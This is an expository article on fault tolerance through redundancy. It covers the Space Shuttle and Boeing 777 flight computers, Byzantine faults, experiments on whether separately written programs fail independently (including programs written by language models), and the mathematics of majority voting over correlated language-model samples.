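The reliability of the set also depended on restoring computers after temporary faults. If such faults were twice as common as permanent ones, never restoring a computer would make the loss of the whole set 16 times as likely as it would be with continual restoration. Restoring computers only during quiet periods in orbit would make it 1.6 times as likely, so NASA had the crew restore them then.

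None of this protected against a mistake in the program that all four computers ran. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, the agency added a backup because of this risk and concern about the complicated synchronisation. In a paper on the backup, Humphrey and Price note that the main program had more than 400,000 words of code for the first orbital flight, and that testing every combination of branches would have taken over 10,000 years. NASA considered having a separate team write a complete second version but judged it too expensive. Instead, the fifth computer was given a smaller program, written by a different contractor, that could only bring the Shuttle to a safe orbit or a landing.

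The backup tracked the flight but controlled nothing until the crew switched control to it. It sent no data to the main computers, so its errors could not spread to them. It needed some of their data, and guarded against their errors by voting on the four versions and rejecting implausible values.

The link between the two systems still caused trouble. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned first launch, the crew and technicians could not start the backup while the main program was running, as NASA's Jack Garman recounted later that year. Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, traces the problem to a timing error in the main system. Engineers established only several days after the launch that the mission could have flown safely with the error.

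NASA planned to remove the backup after the test flights, but kept it because errors continued to turn up in the main program even when engineers were making few changes.

### Different processors on the Boeing 777

The Boeing 777, an airliner that pilots control through computers, has three main flight computers. Each contains three separate computing lanes, nine in total (Bartley 2001, *Boeing B-777*). The lanes within a computer check one another, and the three computers compare their commands. Boeing also triplicated the electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths (Yeh 1998, *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*).

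For many signals, the computers select the middle value instead of looking for two identical ones. If three altimeters give 200, 205 and 500 feet, the middle value is 205, so one bad altimeter does no harm even though the good ones differ slightly. If only two altimeters remain and they disagree by more than a set amount, the computers reject both.

Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, but Yeh discusses dissimilarity as a defence against errors that all copies share. The two descriptions are compatible if the lanes do the same calculations on different hardware. In an online discussion, Palin, writing from an address at the electronics company GEC-Marconi, said that the software was written in Ada and that three different compilers translated it for three different processors. Lecture slides from KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, list the processors as an Intel 80486 and one each from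 Motorola and AMD.

This arrangement guards against a design error in one chip or compiler, but not against a mistake in the Ada program or its specification, which all the lanes share. A defect like the one on Ariane 5 could still affect every lane. For such cases, the 777 has a "direct" mode in which the units that drive the control surfaces bypass the three main computers. Two of the spoilers (panels on the wings) also respond to the pilot's wheel through a cable.

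Yeh's later patent application, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (2005), describes channels with only two lanes each, again with different processors and compilers. Two lanes cannot outvote an error, but they can detect it and stop the channel from sending a wrong command.

### Byzantine faults

A *Byzantine fault* occurs when a component sends different values to different receivers. In 1973 NASA asked the research institute SRI to build an experimental computer for controlling aircraft, and the project uncovered such faults, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* explains that the designers made no assumptions about how a failed unit would behave. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport of SRI proved that three units cannot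 always reach agreement if one has a Byzantine fault.

Suppose unit A reads a sensor and sends the value, 0 or 1, to units B and C, which then tell each other what they received. All working units must settle on the same value, and if A works, it must be the value that A sent. Consider what happens when B receives 1 from A, but C reports having received 0:

- If C is faulty and A really sent 1 to both, B must settle on 1.
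- If A is faulty and sent 1 to B but 0 to C, B has exactly the same messages as before, so it still settles on 1. C has received 0 from A and a report of 1 from B. It would have the same messages if A worked and B were faulty, so it must settle on 0. Two working units now disagree.

More rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty unit can keep sending B and C messages that fit these two different situations.

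A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. B, C and D exchange the values they received from A, and each takes a majority vote. If A is faulty and sends them 1, 1 and 0, all three have the same three values after the exchange and choose 1. If D is faulty instead, B and C each get A's true value from A and from each other, so they choose it whatever D sends.

In general, agreement despite f faulty units requires at least 3f + 1 units. If 3f were enough, three computers could each imitate f units and tolerate one faulty computer, which the argument above rules out. KAUST's slides note that a replicated service needs only 2f + 1 copies if faulty units simply stop. Unforgeable signatures also reduce the requirement, because C cannot alter A's signed messages unnoticed. Three units can then agree despite one fault.

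TMR still works with three modules if they all start from the same input. This is hard to ensure when the input comes from a single source, because something as ordinary as a cracked diode can make the modules receive different values. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes how this happened on the Space Shuttle on 13 May 2008, while technicians were loading fuel for mission STS-124.

The diode was in a unit that passed sensor data to the Shuttle's four main computers. The crack shortened some of the electrical pulses, and whether a computer could read them depended on the sensitivity of its receiver. Computer 4 missed them first and disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 disagreed with all the others. During troubleshooting, the last two also disagreed with each other, leaving four different versions of the data. None of the computers was broken. NASA notes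 that four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, but the programs that handled disagreements did not have the right algorithm.

Random damage produced a similar split in laboratory tests of TTP/C, a communication system for cars and aircraft. When researchers bombarded a controller chip with heavy ions, it sometimes sent messages slightly too early. Units with fast clocks accepted these messages and units with slow clocks rejected them, so the working units split into two groups that could not communicate with each other. In several of the many thousands of runs, Byzantine faults made the whole system fail.

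### What service records can show

Tomayko (1985) reports a projection that the Shuttle's computer system would cause the loss of a vehicle only four times in a billion flights. The Shuttle made more than a hundred successful flights, according to IBM's *The Space Shuttle program*. But 100 flights without a computer-caused loss would show, with 95% confidence, only that such losses occur on fewer than about 3% of flights, a limit over seven million times the projected rate. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is as low as projected would take about 750 million flights without such a loss.

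Airliners fly much more often, but their reliability targets are also too strict to confirm from flight records. Driscoll (2010), in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for one hour as an example of a typical requirement. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for about 1,000 years without a failure to demonstrate that rate. The evidence for such figures therefore has to come mainly from calculations, which depend on assumptions about independence. If a module fails once in 10,000 hours, β must be below 1 in 100,000 to meet the target. To confirm that directly, an engineer would have to observe about 300,000 module failures without finding one with a shared cause.

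Driscoll argues in the slides that designers often dismiss a type of failure as "not credible" when it is far more likely than the requirements allow. Incident reports reveal types of failure that the calculations left out, but they don't show how often those failures occur. For example, NASA's timeline of aerospace failures (2024) includes both Ariane 5 and STS-124, but not the number of uneventful flights, which is needed to calculate a rate.

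Service records also apply only to the conditions in which a system has operated. Lions suggests that engineers left the alignment software unchanged for Ariane 5 because it had worked well on Ariane 4.

Records provide the least information about backups that nobody has had to use. When Chevers wrote his account, no Shuttle crew had ever switched to the backup, and NASA had cancelled a plan to try it in orbit. In ground testing, the backup's developers saved money by reusing data from the main program's tests, and in one case the two programs agreed closely but were both wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but the developers then began doing some of their analysis independently.

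## Experiments on whether separately written programs fail independently

Software fails because of mistakes that are in the program from the start, not because it wears out. Identical copies contain the same mistakes, as the two units on Ariane 5 did.

Running identical copies of a program helps with some bugs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The pair survived 82% of software failures, because many bugs appear only when a program is in a particular internal state, and the two copies were often in different states. If a bug depends only on the input, both copies fail, so the backup has to be a different program.

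In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification without communicating. The programs run on the same inputs, and a voter returns the majority output. Avizienis conjectured that teams working separately would rarely make mistakes that caused similar errors at the same time.

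If separately written programs failed independently, the formula for triple modular redundancy would apply to them. Some advocates concluded that each version could be less reliable than a program used alone would need to be, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

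### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

The best-known test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 programs from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program checked simulated radar data against 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and then decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed.

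The students wrote their programs in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per input, each true-or-false or similar, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure. The experimenters estimated that a million inputs represented about twenty years of use, assuming one unusual radar event every ten minutes.

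Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or about 1%. The average was 702 failures, or 0.07%.

The hypothesis under test was that the versions failed independently. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, independence gives the probability that no version fails on an input:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability P₁ that exactly one version fails is a similar sum of products, and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, two or more versions should fail on about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

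| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Inputs on which three or more versions failed are even harder to explain by chance. If the versions failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of such inputs in the million would be less than one, but there were 704.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so the overlap did not come from students at one university learning the same habits. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

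Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. Some faults that caused no shared failures were ordinary slips, such as writing y[i] instead of y[j]. The 200 acceptance tests missed that mistake, which caused 1,297 failures in the million test runs.

The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers forgot to check one of these cases. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of the code was different. Whenever the omission made the second program fail, the first failed too.

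Voting still helped a great deal in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues point out that three-version systems built from these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. The published counts suggest an even larger improvement. Averaged over all 2,925 possible trios, a majority failed on about 37 inputs in a million, against 702 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the figure for trios would have been about one in a million, so trios failed more than thirty times as often as an engineer assuming independence would have calculated. Some trios were less reliable than some of the single programs.

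### The objections

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. Avizienis wrote that it measured only a "casual programming process" and that proper N-version programming would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

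The critics' main evidence was a UCLA study in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the study had not tested whether failures were independent. It had counted identical faults, but a voter compares outputs, and two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes.

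Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* that apparently different logical errors in their experiment's programs caused correlated failures, because some special inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution. They thought that minor changes in how the programmers worked would make little difference.

Joseph argued that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure was insufficient for life-critical software, but said that the students had tested their programs beforehand and that the 200 tests were only an entry check. The programs' average failure rate of 0.07% was also lower than any the UCLA group had published. One UCLA experiment reported 27%, though its inputs may have been deliberately difficult. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson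 found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind shared failures. This makes sense if test designers overlook the same cases as programmers.

The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much variety, because its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. The reply was that the longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers fewer choices. Both programs were tiny by industrial standards.

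Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is stronger. The experiment counted a failure of the whole system whenever a majority of versions were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. But if three versions give three different answers, the voter can at least detect the problem, and a railway can then turn its signals red. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has still failed if it produces no output when one is required. This is true of an aircraft, which has to keep flying. The count of 1,255 is therefore relevant to whether a system can keep working, but it may overstate how often a voter would accept a wrong answer.

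The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA project whose researchers included Kelly. Four universities produced 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and the results again contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. Voting again helped, reducing the failure rate from 0.6% of inputs for single versions to 0.02% for three-version systems. Like the earlier studies, the project used students, and nobody has shown how much the result would change with experienced professionals. In the 1986 experiment, a programmer with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none made mistakes that led to the same failures.

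### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that if some inputs are harder than others, we should expect correlated failures even among programs whose writers never communicate.

They treat writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that programmers might write for a specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. Now draw two programs independently, which is the most that keeping teams apart could achieve. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². On a randomly chosen input, they both fail with a probability equal to the average of θ², which is

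P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average of θ over all inputs, or the failure rate of a typical version. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Independence would give only the first term. The variance is positive unless every input that occurs is equally hard, so versions written separately in this way will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts.

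Suppose 99% of inputs are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 1% are hard, with a failure rate of 10%:

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| One given version fails | 0.1% | 10% | 0.199% |
| Two given versions both fail | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.0101% |

Within each class, the failures are independent, so the chance that both versions fail is the square of the chance that one does. Over all inputs, independence would predict 0.199% squared, or about 0.0004%, but the true figure is 25 times higher because an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one. Only 1% of inputs are hard, but they account for half of each version's failures. Once one version has failed, the chance that the other fails rises from 0.2% to about 5%.

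With three versions and a perfect voter, the system in this example fails on 0.028% of inputs. That is one-seventh of a single version's failure rate, but if the versions failed independently, it would be 1/168.

Extra versions can partly make up for correlated failures. Eckhardt and Lee considered versions that fail on average on two in 10,000 inputs, where even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. The system would need 17 versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula suggests five would be enough.

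If θ is above one half for some inputs, most versions get those inputs wrong, and a larger vote is more likely to fail on them. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure rate approaches the share of inputs for which θ is above one half (plus half the share for which it is exactly one half). In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the system is most reliable with seven versions, and adding more makes it less reliable. Adding versions can reduce reliability even when the average failure rate is tiny.

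The model explains shared failures without assuming that the teams communicated or that the specification was flawed. But it doesn't help an engineer predict the reliability of a particular system. Estimating θ for even one input would require many separately written versions. The formula also describes an average over all the pairs of versions that programmers might produce, but any two particular versions may fail on completely different inputs.

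### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

The result is less discouraging if the teams work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, gave each development method its own difficulty function. A method here could mean a programming language, a way of testing, or any other set of constraints on a team. If one program comes from method A and another from method B, then

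P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

A modified version of the earlier example shows how. In it, 1% of inputs are hard only for method A, a different 1% are hard only for method B, and the other 98% are easy for both. Each method still fails on 0.199% of inputs, and two programs written by the same method still fail together on about 101 inputs in a million. If programs failed independently, two would fail together on about four inputs in a million. One program from each method would fail together on about three.

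Negative covariance is possible, but there is little evidence that engineers can produce it on purpose. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance calculated from the 1986 programs was positive. It was negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they call that experiment rather contrived. They think different methods will usually at least reduce the covariance, which is useful even if it stays positive.

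They also warn that a second method may have different weaknesses but be so much less reliable that the pair does worse than two programs written by the better method. When a vote needs two correct versions out of three, one can construct cases where mixing methods does harm even though all the methods have the same average failure rate.

### Programs written by language models

N-version programming was expensive because each version needed its own team. A language model can write another version for very little money, so researchers are again studying whether separately written versions fail independently.

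In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents and the original missile specification. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

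Most of the faulty versions contained the same geometry mistake. Two of the conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the second circle is much larger, so the program wrongly finds that the points do not fit. The mistake appeared in programs written by agents from different companies and in all three languages.

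Across all 17,296 possible trios, majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It removed mistakes found in only one version, including those in a program that failed 10,469 times, but it could not help when two of the three versions shared the circle mistake. Ron and colleagues regard these results as strong evidence that the method is useful. The benefit looks smaller when measured by the share of systems that never failed, which was 68% for trios and 56% for single programs.

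That experiment used only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, chosen for moderate difficulty. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust under three prompting strategies: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination of model, language and prompt produced five samples per problem, or about 200,000 programs in all. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests.

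Their test for shared failures compares two programs at a time. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and the other fails Fⱼ, and the failures fall at random, the expected number of tests that both fail is

E = FᵢFⱼ / T

Suppose one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four. If they fail independently, they should share 1.2 failures on average. If they share three, the excess is 1.8, or about 2.4 standard deviations, which would happen by chance only 3% of the time. Because the formula starts from each program's own number of failures, two programs don't count as correlated just because both fail often.

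On ordinary inputs, the average excess was 2.04 standard deviations, and 65.9% of pairs overlapped significantly more than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, these figures rose to 3.39 and 71.8%.

Part of the increase arises because each problem had ten ordinary tests but about 21 edge cases, and the same degree of overlap gives a larger excess when there are more tests. After allowing for this, the correlation still rises from roughly 0.68 to 0.77, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means failing on exactly the same tests. The expected overlap is also calculated as if all the tests in a group were equally hard. If they are not, programs will share failures for the reason that Eckhardt and Lee gave. This makes the cause of the shared failures harder to identify, but it makes no difference to a voter, because the programs are wrong together either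 way.

The next question was how much voting helped. The researchers counted a set of programs as correct on a problem only if its majority passed every test. They then divided the actual gain in reliability by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

| Programs in the vote | Reliability, all sets | Share of possible gain, all sets | Reliability, same-model sets | Share of possible gain, same-model sets |
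|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The same-model sets in the table have higher reliability mostly because of the filtering, so the table doesn't show that using one model is better. Strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they supplied a disproportionate number of the same-model sets, which therefore started from a higher level. The same-model sets gained less from voting. All twelve models got a larger share of the possible gain when combined with other models than when combined with more samples of their own.

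Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for something unconventional. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, which inputs are hard seems to depend mainly on the choice of model. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five.

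Still, no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Anyone who could identify the best model in advance would therefore have done better using it alone. The study left out the largest frontier models, so it doesn't show whether they would fail together as often.

The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 of the problems. Some failures had an obvious shared cause. On one problem, 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs because they used a slow method, and four models had written 209 of them. Other programs failed different tests for much the same reason. On a problem about which values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of examining how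 the values were arranged. Counting shared test failures can therefore make programs look more different than they are.

### Failure rates in service

Experiments like these can show that versions' failures are dependent for a given task and set of inputs. Showing independence is much harder, because joint failures would be so rare that even a long test without one would be little evidence of it. Flight records cannot confirm the reliability targets for airliners for the same reason.

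Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability levels life-critical systems require. Testing the finished system avoids that assumption but is practical only for modest reliability targets. For example, 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, according to Littlewood and colleagues.

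The failure rate also depends on how often each kind of input occurs. The inputs in the 1986 experiment followed a profile that people at Boeing considered realistic. Contest problems have no such profile, so a reliability of 0.91 in Nogueira and colleagues' study means that 91% of the combinations of problem and program set passed every test, not that a program in use has a 91% chance of handling its next input correctly.

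Evidence from actual service is limited. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design in the aircraft and railway systems that used separate versions. The versions sometimes disagreed, but a disagreement may come from a brief hardware fault instead of a programming mistake. Airbus used separately written programs in the A320, A330 and A340, though certification of those aircraft did not rely on them. Boeing decided against separate versions for the 777 because keeping them separate would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

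## What the mathematics of voting says about repeated samples

Samples from a language model are independent in one sense and correlated in another. If someone sends the same prompt to the same model many times, the sampling program draws fresh random numbers each time and no sample depends on another, so the errors on that question are independent. Errors in hardware components are rarely this close to independent.

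Across a set of questions, the errors are correlated because some questions are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee's identity describes the same effect for separately written programs.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured both correlations on 500 mathematics problems, using five sessions with one small model and 256 samples per problem in each session. The correlation was 0.0007 within a problem and 0.40 across problems. Liu (2026) notes in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that samples for the same question can still be dependent if the service reuses hidden state between calls. A cache that returns a stored answer is an extreme case.

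Confusing the two senses can make voting look far more effective than it is. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) assumes that different random seeds make errors independent, and calculates that five votes reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11%. That figure is about right if the model has a 5% chance of error on every task. But a model that always fails on 5% of tasks and never on the others has the same average error rate, and no number of votes will reduce it. Patel and colleagues do discuss correlated errors later in the paper, and spread the votes over several models.

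*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, estimates the correlation between votes separately for each problem. All 19 estimates are negative, and Nitarach concludes that there is no correlation left for more varied prompts to remove. But the estimates contain no information about correlation, because the formula takes the problem's success rate from the same N votes and so reduces to −1/(N − 1) however the votes were split. This is −0.5 for three votes and −0.143 for eight, which matches the report.

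### The vote converges to the modal answer

The *modal answer* is the answer a model gives most often to a particular prompt. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of producing that answer. A plurality vote therefore converges to the modal answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Over a set of questions, accuracy converges to the share of questions whose modal answer is right, a limit that Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

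For the vote to succeed as the number of samples grows without limit, the right answer only has to be more likely than each wrong answer, even if its probability is below one half. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this by comparing the right answer with a wrong one. As samples are added, the chance that the right answer gets more votes approaches 1 if it is more likely than the wrong one, 0 if it is less likely, and one half if they are equally likely.

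Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its errors divide equally among three wrong answers, each has a 20% share, and the chance that the right answer wins the vote approaches 100% as votes are added. Three votes raise it to 44.8%, with ties broken at random. If the model's errors are all the same wrong answer, each extra pair of votes lowers the chance of success toward zero.

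In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) separate these two ways a question can be difficult. A question's *bewilderment* is the chance that the model gives a wrong answer other than the most popular one. Its *deceptiveness* is the chance that the model gives the most popular wrong answer, given that it gives either that answer or the right one. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the right answer if deceptiveness is below one half. Bewilderment only affects how many samples the vote needs. The vote will therefore end up right on a question with 35% right answers, 15% for the most popular wrong answer and the rest scattered, but not on one with 40% right answers and 60% for a single wrong answer.

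The number of samples needed depends on the margin γ between the modal answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K samples return the modal answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2)

where A is the number of possible answers. With four possible answers and a margin of 20 percentage points, 205 samples are enough for 95% confidence. With a margin of 5 points, the formula asks for about 3,300. These numbers are cautious, and fewer samples will usually do, but a quarter of the margin always means sixteen times as many samples in the bound.

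The difference between a majority and a plurality can be large. In Bay and Yearick's data, the right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on 80% of questions. On the other 20%, it is right 20% of the time, and all its errors on a given question are the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the results for a model that is right 80% of the time on every question.

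| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions | If errors were independent across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 81.5% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.8% | 81.1% | 94.2% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Voting removes the occasional errors on easy questions and the occasional successes on hard ones. Three votes achieve most of the gain on easy questions, but the losses on hard ones keep growing as votes are added, so accuracy peaks at three votes and then falls back toward its starting value. The limit equals the starting value only because, with the numbers chosen here, the gain on easy questions and the loss on hard ones are both four percentage points. An even number of votes would not help, because with two possible answers and random tie-breaking, four votes are exactly as accurate as three.

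The error correlation ρ in this example is about 0.56. If q is the model's chance of being right on a question and a is its average accuracy, then

ρ = Var(q) / (a(1 − a))

The variance is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.09, and dividing it by 0.8 × 0.2 gives 0.5625. Two samples are both wrong on 13% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. If one sample is wrong, the chance that the next is also wrong rises from 20% to 65%.

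Now suppose that the errors on hard questions are spread equally over eight wrong answers, each with a 10% share. The right answer, at 20%, is now the most common, so accuracy in the limit rises from 80% to 100%. But ρ is still 0.5625, because it depends only on whether each answer is right, not on whether the wrong answers agree.

### Condorcet's theorem and correlated jurors

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic theorem about majority votes in 1785. It applies when jurors choose between two options, one of them correct. If the jurors are independent and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises as the jury grows (through odd numbers) and approaches 1. If each juror is right less than half the time, the chance approaches 0 instead. Von Neumann's formula for a three-input vote is the case of three jurors.

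The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can be correlated even when jurors never influence one another, because the jurors may share evidence, concepts or a noisy room. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that a shared body of evidence is often the common cause of the votes in a courtroom. For repeated samples, the common causes are the prompt and the trained network.

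One remedy is to hold the common causes fixed and apply the theorem to each situation separately. The votes are then independent, but the jurors must be right more than half the time in every situation, including those with misleading evidence. The encyclopedia calls this a tension between independence and competence, and repeated samples are an unusually clear example. Fixing the question makes the samples independent, but on a hard question the model may be right only 20% of the time.

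A weaker condition on competence avoids the conflict. Jurors' competence must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, competence must be 80% at least as often as it is 20%. Larger juries are then at least as accurate as smaller ones, although they may never become infallible. The worked example fails this condition because it has questions with 20% accuracy but none with 80%, so accuracy can fall when the number of votes rises from three to five.

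*Bridging Dependence* (2026) points out that there is no universal level of correlation below which voting always works, since one correlation value ρ cannot describe every pair in a group. Repeated samples from one model are simpler, and Liu proves an exact condition for three votes. If average accuracy a is above one half, three votes are certain to beat one whenever ρ is below 1 − 1/(2a). At 80% accuracy, this limit is 0.375.

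A developer can check the condition by asking each question in a test set twice. The condition requires pairs with one right and one wrong answer to be more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. In the worked example, these pairs occur 14% and 13% of the time, respectively, so the guarantee does not apply, even though three votes still help.

### Effective votes

Correlated votes contain less information than the same number of independent ones. A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

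N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Nitarach calculates that eight votes with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 3.3 here, however large N becomes.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If N answers are independent, the share of correct answers has variance a(1 − a)/N. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the share is only as precise as it would be with N_eff independent answers. Survey designers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household.

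Bay and Yearick stress that the effective number of samples is exact for estimating average accuracy, but not for predicting how often a vote picks the right answer. At the correlations they found, between 0.4 and 0.6, even 10,000 samples per question estimate a model's score only about as well as two independent ones would. A tester who wants a better estimate should add questions.

Ferreira uses the effective number to predict voting accuracy anyway, by putting it into an approximate version of Condorcet's formula. For the worked example, this predicts about 84% accuracy in the limit. The true figure is 80% if the hard questions have one popular wrong answer, and 100% if the wrong answers scatter. Ferreira describes the prediction as a conservative lower bound because errors on open-ended questions usually scatter, but it is too high when they don't. The predicted accuracy also rises steadily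 with N, so it cannot reproduce the fall in accuracy after three votes.

### Shared shocks and the general case

A simple model of correlation is a shared shock. In the version that Anchan and Sen (2026) use in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, one random draw decides all the votes together with probability ρ, and otherwise the votes are independent. If p is the error rate of one sample, the error rate after N votes is

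ρp + (1 − ρ) × (the error rate of N independent votes)

When p is below one half, the second term shrinks to zero as votes are added, but the first stays at ρp, so the error rate cannot fall below that. The beta-factor model of redundant hardware has a floor for the same reason.

With p = 20% and ρ = 0.5625, as in the worked example, the error floor is 11.3%. Accuracy is 84.2% with three votes, 86.2% with five and 88.8% in the limit. But the worked example ends at 80%, despite having the same p and ρ. Under the shared-shock model, the shocks make the model always right on some questions and always wrong on others. It is right 80% of the time on the rest, so voting helps wherever it has any effect. The worked example also includes questions that the model only occasionally gets right, and with enough votes it always gets them wrong.

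Both are special cases of a general model in which the samples are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't matter. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, each question has its own error rate, and with many votes the majority fails on the questions where that rate is above one half. Anchan and Sen emphasise that the majority's limiting error rate therefore depends on the whole distribution of these rates, not just on their average and ρ.

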